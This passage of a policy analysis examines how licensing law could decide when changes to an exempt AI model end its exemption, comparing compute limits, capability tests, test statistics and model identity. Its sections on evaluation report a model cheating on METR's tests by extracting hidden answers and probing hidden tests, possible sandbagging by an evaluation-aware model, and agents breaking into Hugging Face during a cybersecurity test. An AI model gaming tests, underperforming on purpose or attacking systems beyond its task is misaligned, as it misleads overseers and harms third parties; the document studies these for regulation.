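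Cursor also trains Composer by reinforcement learning on its interactions with real users and releases improved versions several times a day. The company would have run the model for those users anyway. A regulator could therefore reasonably treat the sessions as ordinary inference and count only the compute used to adjust the weights, but it would have to say so in the rule.

A sensible rule would leave a failed run's compute out of the total unless its weights, data or generated attempts went into the final model. Without that exception, developers could label useful runs as failures to avoid counting them. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the lost work has no effect on the final weights. Developers do learn from failed experiments, but the total is meant to estimate how much the model has changed.

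A compute rule even has to define a single operation, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. Cursor trained Composer 2 partly with 8-bit numbers, which chips can process faster than 16-bit ones. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a critique of compute rules by the AI developer Cohere, includes uncertainty about how to calculate FLOP among its objections. Legislators can remove most of this uncertainty by specifying in the rule how to count operations.

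### A fixed amount, a share or a running total

The table shows how much training a developer could add to four hypothetical models. The fixed limit comes from a draft international agreement, the share from European guidance and the running total from California's definition of a frontier model.

| Original training | Fixed limit of 10²³ | One third of the original | Running total of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
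| 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 9.99 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | None: already over |

For the model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the original compute is a hundred times the fixed limit. The two methods give the same threshold only for a model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. For smaller models, the one-third rule is stricter.

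A modifier can check a fixed limit using only its own records. The European Commission chose a ratio instead because larger models would reach a fixed limit sooner, but the ratio overcorrects. It allows the most further training on the largest models, which are likely to be the most dangerous. Suppose one model has 10 billion weights and was trained on 200 billion tokens, while another has 100 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion. Fine-tuning the larger model on any given text takes ten times as much compute, but its original training took a hundred times as much. A third of the original compute would therefore be enough to train the smaller model on about 67 billion more tokens and the larger one on about 670 billion.

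A running total of compute shows whether a model has become large, not whether it has changed. A developer whose model took 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross California's line by adding just over 1 percent more. A running total could never act as a trigger for a grandfathered model already over the line.

A fixed limit or a share also needs a rule for repeated changes, since small additions can add up. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Commission's guidelines don't say whether an outsider's successive modifications count together towards the one-third threshold.

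### What MIRI's draft would let people do to old models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its technical governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries could join. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP.

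The draft defines post-training to include any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect, so a company couldn't escape the lower limit by calling a large retraining run a continuation of pre-training. Article IV would divide further training of an existing model into three bands.

| Size of the run | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Train without approval |
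| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Train after reporting the code, the data and the expected compute, and getting written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | Nothing, unless the agreement's technical body authorises an exception |

Most fine-tuning would fall in the lowest band, which requires no approval. A run in that band could use more than 160 times as much compute as fine-tuning a 100-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens. In the middle band, developers could use only training methods from an approved list. The technical body could inspect saved copies of the model during the run and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. It would also approve some small changes to the training procedure in advance, much as the FDA does with predetermined change plans.

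People could keep using the old models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. In their commentary on Article IV, they accept that governments cannot stop people from using such models, but argue that governments can prevent large modifications.

Under MIRI's draft, an old model may stay in use however dangerous it is, but the developer may not make a change that crosses the threshold. This ban differs from every trigger in the older fields of law. A homeowner who crosses FEMA's threshold, for example, may still renovate but must raise the house. A licensing law could use MIRI's figure less severely, by requiring a licence for the modified model.

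Article IV of the draft also limits each training run without a rule for adding runs together, so ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each fall below the prohibition while totaling nine times the limit. The inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, since each is large enough to need their permission. But a developer could also make many additions of just under 10²² FLOP, which don't need approval. The definition of a training run gives some protection against splitting because it includes large-scale searches over training settings, so a developer could not present each trial in such a search as a separate run.

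Under the draft, the compute total is the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers cannot lower it by using 8-bit numbers.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book by MIRI's leaders and has the same limits but a more lenient procedure. A developer would report a run above 10²² FLOP to an international agency, and the run would count as approved if the agency didn't reply within 30 days, though the agency could extend that deadline repeatedly.

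An earlier proposal is much stricter on existing models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit countries from allowing the development, possession or use of any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's obligations include no exception for existing systems and no separate limit for retraining them, though the added compute would presumably count towards the same cap.

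### DeepSeek-R1 under the different rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base model of its V3, mostly with reinforcement learning. R1 writes out its reasoning at length before answering, and it solves far more problems than V3 does on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students.

Scher and colleagues put V3's training at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1's total at about 4 × 10²⁴. The difference is 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the original, but the figures are rounded too heavily for that difference to be reliable, and the real addition could be far smaller. If R1's post-training took only 5 percent as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) as V3's pre-training, and the chips worked equally fast in both, the addition would be 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

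| Rule | Room for additions to V3 | Result if R1 added 1.5 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's fixed limit | 10²³ | Over the limit |
| One third of the original compute | 10²⁴ | Under the limit |
| Running total of 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁴ | Under the limit |

The results of the first two rules would differ in the same way for any addition between 3.3 and 33 percent of V3's compute. Even the literal figure of 10²⁴ would not exceed one third of V3's compute. A licensing law that used the one-third share would probably have let R1 keep an exemption granted to V3.

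The MIRI result is less certain. Chips often do fewer operations per hour when generating text than when training on it, because they spend more time fetching weights from memory. If they ran at less than two-thirds of their pre-training rate, the 5 percent of GPU-hours would amount to less than 10²³ FLOP. GPU-hours are easy to read from a cloud provider's bill, but a regulator that used them instead of FLOP could reach the wrong answer for a model this close to the threshold.

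A better AIME score doesn't establish that R1 is more dangerous than V3. But the ability to work through long problems is useful in many fields, including some that would worry a licensing regulator. The regulator would at least want to test such a model before treating it as unchanged.

### When the addition outgrows the original

Post-training can also be much larger than the training it builds on. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, released Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor continued Kimi's pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

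Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi, and the company confirmed the connection only after users spotted it. Cursor's Lee Robinson then said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor says its own training accounted for 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5, which was released later that year and built on the same version of Kimi.

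| Model | Share from Kimi | Cursor's addition, relative to Kimi's training | Relative to a one-third limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | About 25% | 3 times | 9 times |
| Composer 2.5 | About 15% | 5.7 times | 17 times |

Both models would far exceed a one-third trigger. Cursor has published only the shares, but these are enough to show that both models would also exceed MIRI's limit. Kimi uses 32 billion weights on each token, so three times its training compute could stay below 10²³ FLOP only if Moonshot had trained it on fewer than about 175 billion tokens, and developers train models of this kind on trillions.

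In Cursor's own results, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, up from 61.7 percent for Composer 2. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in several languages, the score rose from 73.7 to 79.8 percent. These results suggest that developers can keep improving an old base model for some time, although Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

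Robinson's estimate calls for some caution because he gave it while Cursor was under pressure to show that Composer was more than a renamed Kimi. Cursor's 85 percent figure also combines continued pre-training and reinforcement learning without separating them. A company that starts from another developer's free model can spend its whole budget on post-training, so Cursor's figures may be a poor guide to how frontier developers divide theirs. Still, the figures show that a base model can account for a small minority of the compute in a commercial product. If a law exempted Kimi and any model built on it, most of the training in Composer 2.5 would be exempt too.

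### What compute can tell a regulator

Developers can estimate compute before training from the model's size and the amount of data they plan to use. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but argue that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Their argument is strong for a rule that requires permission to train, but weaker if the licence is needed only for release, because the developer can test the modified model first.

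Compute is also fairly easy to check when the amounts are large. Training at the frontier takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. MIRI's draft would put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, into monitored facilities. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 50 percent of their top speed with 8-bit numbers, they would take these times to reach each limit:

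| Training compute | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years |

The largest permitted unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed MIRI's post-training limit in under three months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $56,000. This limit would be much harder to enforce than the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, especially for models whose weights anyone can download. A one-third trigger for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be easier to enforce, because reaching it in 73 days would take 1,600 chips.

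The same amount of compute also achieves more every year. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year as methods improve. If post-training followed the same trend, 10²³ FLOP would do as much after two years as 9 × 10²³ does now. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would restrict research and allow only approved training methods. An ordinary licensing law would do neither, so its limit would need to fall regularly. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, objects more broadly that rules based on training compute may quickly go out of date, and notes that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it.

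Compute triggers can miss changes in other ways. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines fine-tuning, enlarging an existing model, relying on inference compute, and reusing what another model has learned. For example, a developer could distill a stronger model into an exempt one, giving the exempt model some of the stronger model's abilities with much less compute than it took to produce them.

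A compute trigger can also catch changes that hardly matter. Cursor, for example, used compute to train extra layers for Composer 2 that predict several tokens ahead so that the model can answer faster. It trained these layers to match the main model's predictions.

Cursor's results suggest that ability still rises with compute, though not in proportion. As the company continued Kimi's pre-training, the model's errors in predicting Cursor's own code fell roughly with the logarithm of compute. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, versions with fewer such errors also did better after reinforcement learning. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement, so going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP helps as much as going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Predicting one company's code is very different from designing a pathogen, and dangerous abilities may not follow the same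 curve. But if they do, they could grow a great deal before a model reached a one-third trigger.

A compute limit low enough to catch those early gains would also catch many harmless updates, so it would be hard to justify ending a model's exemption on compute alone. Regulators could still use a low limit to decide which changes need testing.

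## Capability triggers for AI models

Once a regulator has used a low compute limit to pick out the changes worth testing, it needs a rule for reading the results. Like the emissions test under New Source Review, a capability trigger measures what the changed system does. But an AI model's ability to write malware or design a pathogen has no natural unit such as the ton, so the regulator has to create one by fixing four things in advance:

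- the test set, meaning the questions or tasks and the method of scoring them;
- the way of running the model, including its instructions, its tools and how much computing it may use on each question;
- the baseline, which is the exempt version's score when testers run it in that way;
- the margin by which the changed version must beat the baseline.

The exemption then ends if:

score of changed version − score of exempt version > margin

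This is a relative trigger. An absolute trigger ends the exemption when the changed version reaches a score that the regulator associates with a particular danger, regardless of the baseline. The table applies both triggers to hypothetical models, with a margin of 10 points and a danger level of 60.

| Exempt version | Changed version | Relative trigger | Absolute trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | Exemption ends | Exemption survives |
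| 55 | 62 | Exemption survives | Exemption ends |
| 70 | 73 | Exemption survives | No use: already past 60 |

Under the relative trigger, the model that rises from 30 to 45 loses its exemption although it is still well short of the danger level, while the one that rises from 55 to 62 becomes dangerous and keeps its exemption. An absolute trigger would end the second model's exemption, but it would not respond to changes in a model that was already past the danger level when the legislature exempted it. A law could use both triggers and end the exemption when either is met.

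OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses absolute thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing it. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. The thresholds are described in words, so OpenAI's staff have to judge which test results show that a model has reached one.

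METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain risks, such as AI systems automating AI research. It then judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" relative to those models, partly because OpenAI had not changed its architecture or training incentives in ways critical to those risks.

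### How much of a gain is noise

Test scores depend partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error is the typical size of this random variation. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model answers half of 200 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 3.5 percentage points. A relative trigger compares two such scores, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. Statisticians usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about two standard errors, or 10 points here, so a smaller gain may be noise.

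The next table shows how often a 200-question test would end the exemption, depending on how much the model has really improved.

| True gain | Chance of exceeding a 5-point margin | Chance of exceeding a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 16% | 2% |
| 5 points | 50% | 16% |
| 10 points | 84% | 50% |
| 15 points | 98% | 84% |

About one unimproved model in six would lose its exemption by chance under the 5-point margin, and half the models that had really gained 10 points would keep theirs under the 10-point margin. Lengthening the test to 2,000 questions would reduce the standard error of the difference to 1.6 points. A 5-point margin would then almost always separate a model that has gained nothing from one that has gained 10 points.

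A regulator can also make a short test more precise by giving both versions the same questions. Two versions of one model usually succeed and fail on many of the same questions, so the regulator only has to look at those where their results differ. If the results differ on 20 percent of 200 questions, the standard error of the gain is about 3.2 points, instead of 5 with separate sets of questions.

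Legislators must also decide who bears the risk of an unclear result. Suppose the margin is 10 points and the measured gain is 4. On a 200-question test, the true gain could plausibly be from −6 to 14. On a 2,000-question test, the range narrows to between 1 and 7. If the regulator has to prove that the gain exceeds the margin, the exemption survives with either test. If the developer has to prove that it doesn't, the exemption survives only with the longer test, so the developer has a reason to pay for more questions.

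Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once accepted a similar burden of proof. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

### Two scores for the same model

How testers run a model can affect its results much more than statistical error does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that present tasks to a model and carry out the actions it chooses.

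With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
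|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published its best scores with the two harnesses, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, on the same day. The 37-point gap is several times any margin a regulator would likely choose. With the Standard harness, changing only the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points. A fixed dollar budget wouldn't have made the results agree either, since the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7 percent run about $26,000.

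News coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The apparent gain of 92 points falls to 55 when both models use the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already complained that the Standard harness held Sol back. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI got higher scores by retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

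Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and weak elicitation of the exempt version produces a baseline that is too low. Suppose an exempt model scores 8 percent in baseline testing but would have scored 24 with better settings. The developer makes a minor update, and the updated model scores 26 with the better settings. It seems to have gained 18 points, but 16 of them come from the settings. Developers would prefer the opposite mistake, in which testers get the most out of the exempt version and run the changed one badly, because it makes the gain look smaller. A factory owner under New Source Review can similarly choose the two busiest years of the last ten as a baseline.

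A relative trigger needs the same harness and settings for both versions of the model, while an absolute trigger needs the best available harness, because a criminal trying to misuse the model won't limit himself to the official one. ARC Prize makes a similar distinction and plans to publish both kinds of result. Its Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and its Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with its developer's features. Whether a new harness counts as a change to the model is a separate legal question.

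### Scoring a model that cheats

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

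The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts. Suppose an exempt earlier version had a time horizon of 12 hours, and the law ended the exemption if a changed version's horizon was more than twice as long.

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
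| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This makes sense for measuring whether a model can do honest work, but it is less clearly right for a licensing regulator, because getting around a test's restrictions takes skill, some of which would be useful for hacking.

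Choosing a convention in advance wouldn't have settled the matter, because the first two confidence intervals both include 24 hours and METR does not consider any of its figures robust. METR used other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models. A regulator would sometimes have to do the same, so the law should specify what other evidence the regulator can use when the main test fails.

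### Saturated tests and hidden abilities

A model can also score so high on a test that the test can no longer measure much improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100 percent on the hacking test ExploitBench. A relative trigger with a 10-point margin can never end the exemption of a model that starts above 90 percent. The regulator would have to write a harder test and run the exempt version on it to get a new baseline, which is possible only if someone has kept the old weights.

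A licensing regulator has to worry more about scores that are too low than about the inflated scores that concern most AI test designers, such as those of a model trained on the test questions. A developer that wants to keep an exemption could train the changed model to refuse questions like those in the test, which would lower its score without removing the underlying ability. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder. Testers can also ask for a version without the refusals, as Anthropic did in its 2025 policy, which required tests on models without the safety training that might hide their abilities.

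Some models may hide their abilities without any instruction from the developer. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model does this, OpenAI would either find a way to elicit its real performance or use a "conservative upper bound" on it. Using an upper bound keeps a sandbagging model from looking safe, but testers can only guess at the bound if they don't know how much the model is holding back.

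### Deciding when to test

Running a full set of dangerous-capability tests after every small update would be slow and expensive. A hybrid trigger avoids this by using something easy to count, such as compute or months, to set when a developer must test. Whether the exemption survives then depends on the test result. Leading developers have tried several ways of timing tests under their own safety policies. Nine of the policies that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* address how often to test.

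Anthropic's 2025 policy had the clearest rule. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- a fourfold increase in effective compute, based on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks;
- six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in getting results from the model.

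Effective compute combines the amount of training compute with improvements in training methods. If a new model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with four times its training compute, effective compute has risen fourfold. A developer could achieve this by using twice as much compute and methods that are twice as efficient. MIRI's draft treaty assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a developer could achieve the same fourfold rise in about 15 months without using more compute.

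Effective compute therefore measures performance, though it is expressed in units of training. Anthropic planned to track it during pre-training and said that how best to do so was an open research question. It had no equivalent measure for post-training, so it used calendar time. The first version of the policy had allowed only three months between assessments. Anthropic lengthened the interval in 2024 because the shorter one had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

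Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer includes either number. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. If it determines that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it must publish this analysis within 30 days. A licensing law that copied this wording would leave developers to decide whether their own models remain exempt, as California's law leaves them to decide when a changed model needs a new report.

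Google uses a quick check to decide whether a longer one is necessary. After a post-training run, its staff look at the model's size, origins and scores on general tests, and may add some automated tests for dangerous abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses the term "substantial modification". A later version of a model needs a full new assessment if it has meaningfully improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A modest gain in virology might therefore require a new assessment even though a large gain in translation probably would not. OpenAI ties its measurements to releases. Because it now releases models more often, it combines automated tests with occasional deeper studies.

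The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a similar structure. A developer whose model poses systemic risk decides in advance when to run lighter tests, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development. It must update its full report to the European Commission's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. The Code's examples include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, new tools or more compute at inference. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

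A licensing law could combine these ideas. For example, it could require a test before release whenever the compute added since the last test exceeds 10²² FLOP, and otherwise every six months. The test would have 2,000 questions, and the exemption would end if the model's score rose by more than 10 points.

| Change to an exempt model | When the developer must test | Gain | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
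| Fine-tuning on medical questions (6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) | At the six-month check | 1 point | Survives |
| Training extra layers for faster replies (3 × 10²² FLOP) | Before release | 0 points | Survives |
| Reinforcement learning on long problems (1.5 × 10²³ FLOP) | Before release | 18 points | Ends |
| Distilling a stronger model (5 × 10²¹ FLOP) | At the six-month check | 15 points | Ends, up to six months late |

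The developer that added layers had to run a test but kept its exemption, which it would have lost under a pure compute limit of 10²² FLOP. The six-month check eventually catches the distilled model, but its developer might have replaced it by then, since many models are on sale for only about six months. A shorter interval between checks or a quick automated test before every release would reduce this delay.

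### Testing after the change

The main objection to capability triggers is that by the time a test shows that a change has made a model dangerous, the dangerous model already exists. Someone could steal its weights, and the developer's own staff may already be using it. Recent events have strengthened this objection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites an incident in July when the company's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so the harm happened during the test itself. It also reports early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI confirmed in September that Astra had reached that level.

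A developer that has just finished an expensive training run could pressure a regulator to approve the result, as a power plant owner can by building before getting an air permit. But the developer can store the modified model and keep selling the old version, while the owner of a half-rebuilt plant can't go back to running the old one. If the danger comes mainly from customers misusing the model, testing before release is early enough.

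For dangers that arise during development, testing has to begin before training ends. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can test each one. They can also stop short of the danger level by using an earlier warning level, which Google calls an alert threshold. One way to calculate it is:

alert level = danger level − expected gain before the next test − allowance for error

Suppose the danger level is 60 points and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points. A fourfold increase then adds about 6. On a 200-question test, two standard errors are 7 points, so the alert level is 60 − 6 − 7, or 47. Past that level, the developer could test after every doubling of effective compute, which would limit the expected gain between tests to about 3 points. Similarly, if a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to limit further training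 to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

This calculation works only if ability grows smoothly. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer between tested models and the danger level, but the company later dropped it because testing methods were not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Regulators could rely less on forecasts by requiring developers to get permission before very large additions, whose compute they know in advance, and to maintain security and monitoring during training. OpenAI adopted such monitoring for all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

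Capability triggers don't help much once a model's weights are public, because outsiders can modify the model and publish the result without testing it. For these models, testing is most useful before the original developer publishes the weights, and it should include the fine-tuning that outsiders could afford.

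## Deciding whether it is still the same model

A capability trigger compares a changed model with the exempt version it came from, so it must be clear which version that is. If a developer averages the weights of two exempt models, either could be the baseline, and a new model trained on an exempt model's answers may have no baseline. The law therefore has to define when a later model counts as a version of an earlier one.

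Legislators could choose among six criteria: identical weights, descent from the same base weights, the same architecture, the same behaviour, the same maker and the same product name. The table shows the results of applying the first four criteria to each of seven changes. "Same" means that the changed model would still count as the exempt model under that criterion.

| Change | Identical weights | Descent | Architecture | Behaviour |
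|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune | New | Same | Same | Usually same |
| Long reinforcement learning run | New | Same | Same | New |
| Merger with another model | New | Same, for both parents | Same | Depends on the mixture |
| New student model trained on its outputs | New | New | Either | Often similar |
| Conversion to a mixture of experts | New | Same | New | Similar until further training |
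| Added image input | New | Same | New | New for images |
| New tool harness | Same | Same | Same | Often new |

The maker and the product name depend on who makes the change and what they call the result, so each criterion could give either answer in any row.

Requiring identical weights is the easiest criterion to check, because anyone with both files can compare them number by number. But under this criterion, fine-tuning a model on a few hundred recipes produces a new one. The criterion is acceptable if the new model only has to stay below the compute and capability triggers, but much too strict if the new model immediately faces full regulation.

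A shared architecture is weak evidence that two models are the same. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) examined 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. Developers had trained six from scratch and made the rest by further training existing models. If an exemption followed the architecture, exempting one of these models would exempt all 21. The exemption would also still apply after reinforcement learning like that which turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1.

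Behaviour matters more to a regulator, but it is a poor test of whether a model is still the same one. Zhu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that models gave to possible next tokens. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further, differed more from Llama 2 on this measure than two independently trained models did. A regulator can use behaviour to decide whether an exemption ends, but only after using some other criterion to choose which models to compare.

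### Changes that compute can miss

A developer can merge two models by combining their weights, for example by taking 60 percent of each weight from one model and 40 percent from the other. The merged model can inherit strengths from both without further training. *FNF* (2026), a paper on tracing models, gives the example of EvoLLM-JP-7B, which combines a Japanese-language model with two mathematics models. Merging two models of 7 billion weights takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, roughly a five-hundred-billionth of a 10²² FLOP limit. A regulator could count the second parent's training as part of the change, but would need to identify that parent.

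A merger also makes it harder to choose the baseline for a capability trigger. Suppose one exempt model scores 50 in biology and 20 in hacking, the other scores 20 and 50, and the merged model scores 45 in both. The merged model has gained nothing over the better parent on each test, but it has gained 25 points over each parent in one of the two subjects. Comparing it with each parent separately is safer, since somebody planning an attack might need both skills.

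In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the weights. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. A developer can convert a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its blocks to make the experts, adding routers and training the result further.

Suppose the dense model has 10 billion weights, with 7 billion of them in the blocks the developer copies. With eight copies of each block and two in use at a time, the converted model has 59 billion weights but uses only 17 billion on each token. Training it on 50 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below a 10²² limit. If the original training covered 2 trillion tokens, that is also only about 4 percent of the original compute. The added compute is therefore a poor indicator that the model has become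 almost six times as large.

To add image input, a developer connects the model to an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that the model can process much like text tokens. The developer then trains the connection and sometimes the rest of the model. This may take little compute if the encoder already exists and the model's original weights stay fixed. A test with only written questions might then show no difference, even though the model could now interpret a photograph of a laboratory.

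Training a student model on an exempt model's outputs takes compute, but it doesn't modify the exempt model. If the student starts from random weights, it is a new model and should face full regulation, however closely its answers resemble its teacher's. A new tool harness needs no training, so a rule triggered by training compute doesn't cover it, even though changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points.

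Some of these changes resemble those the aircraft rule treats as significant. Converting a dense model to a mixture of experts is like altering an aircraft's general configuration. Replacing the mechanism inside a model's layers is more like changing the principles of construction. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, is a hybrid with some layers taken from the ordinary language model Mistral 7B. Adding image input might invalidate the assumptions behind the original approval if the regulator had tested the model only on text.

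A long reinforcement learning run leaves configuration and construction unchanged, so a regulator that relied on those two tests would miss it. The FAA's test for a new type certificate, which depends on how much of the old evidence still holds, may be more useful. An AI regulator could ask how much of the earlier safety testing still applies to the changed model.

### One model, two products

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable has additional safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, which Mythos may answer. They are therefore the same model if judged by their weights, but not if judged by name or behaviour.

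Weights are the better basis for an exemption here, because anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards can use the same underlying abilities. But if a developer removed the safeguards from an exempt model, customers could do more harm with it even though the weights hadn't changed. The law could make the exemption conditional on the developer keeping the existing safeguards or equivalent ones. *Stemma* (2026), a paper on tracing models through their answers, similarly distinguishes an underlying model from the configuration in which people use it.

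One product name can also cover several models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the product passed some higher-risk requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Version numbers are also an unreliable guide to how much a model has changed. Anthropic calls the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 a new one, even though the version number only rose from 5 to 5.1. Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 share the same Kimi base, but Cursor put nearly twice as much of its own training compute into the second.

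### Old engines in new trucks

American truck builders faced the same question with gliders. A glider kit is a new truck without an engine, and an assembler installs an engine and drivetrain from an older truck. If the law dates the finished truck by its engine, the new truck gets the older truck's exemption. Environmental advocates called this a dangerously polluting loophole.

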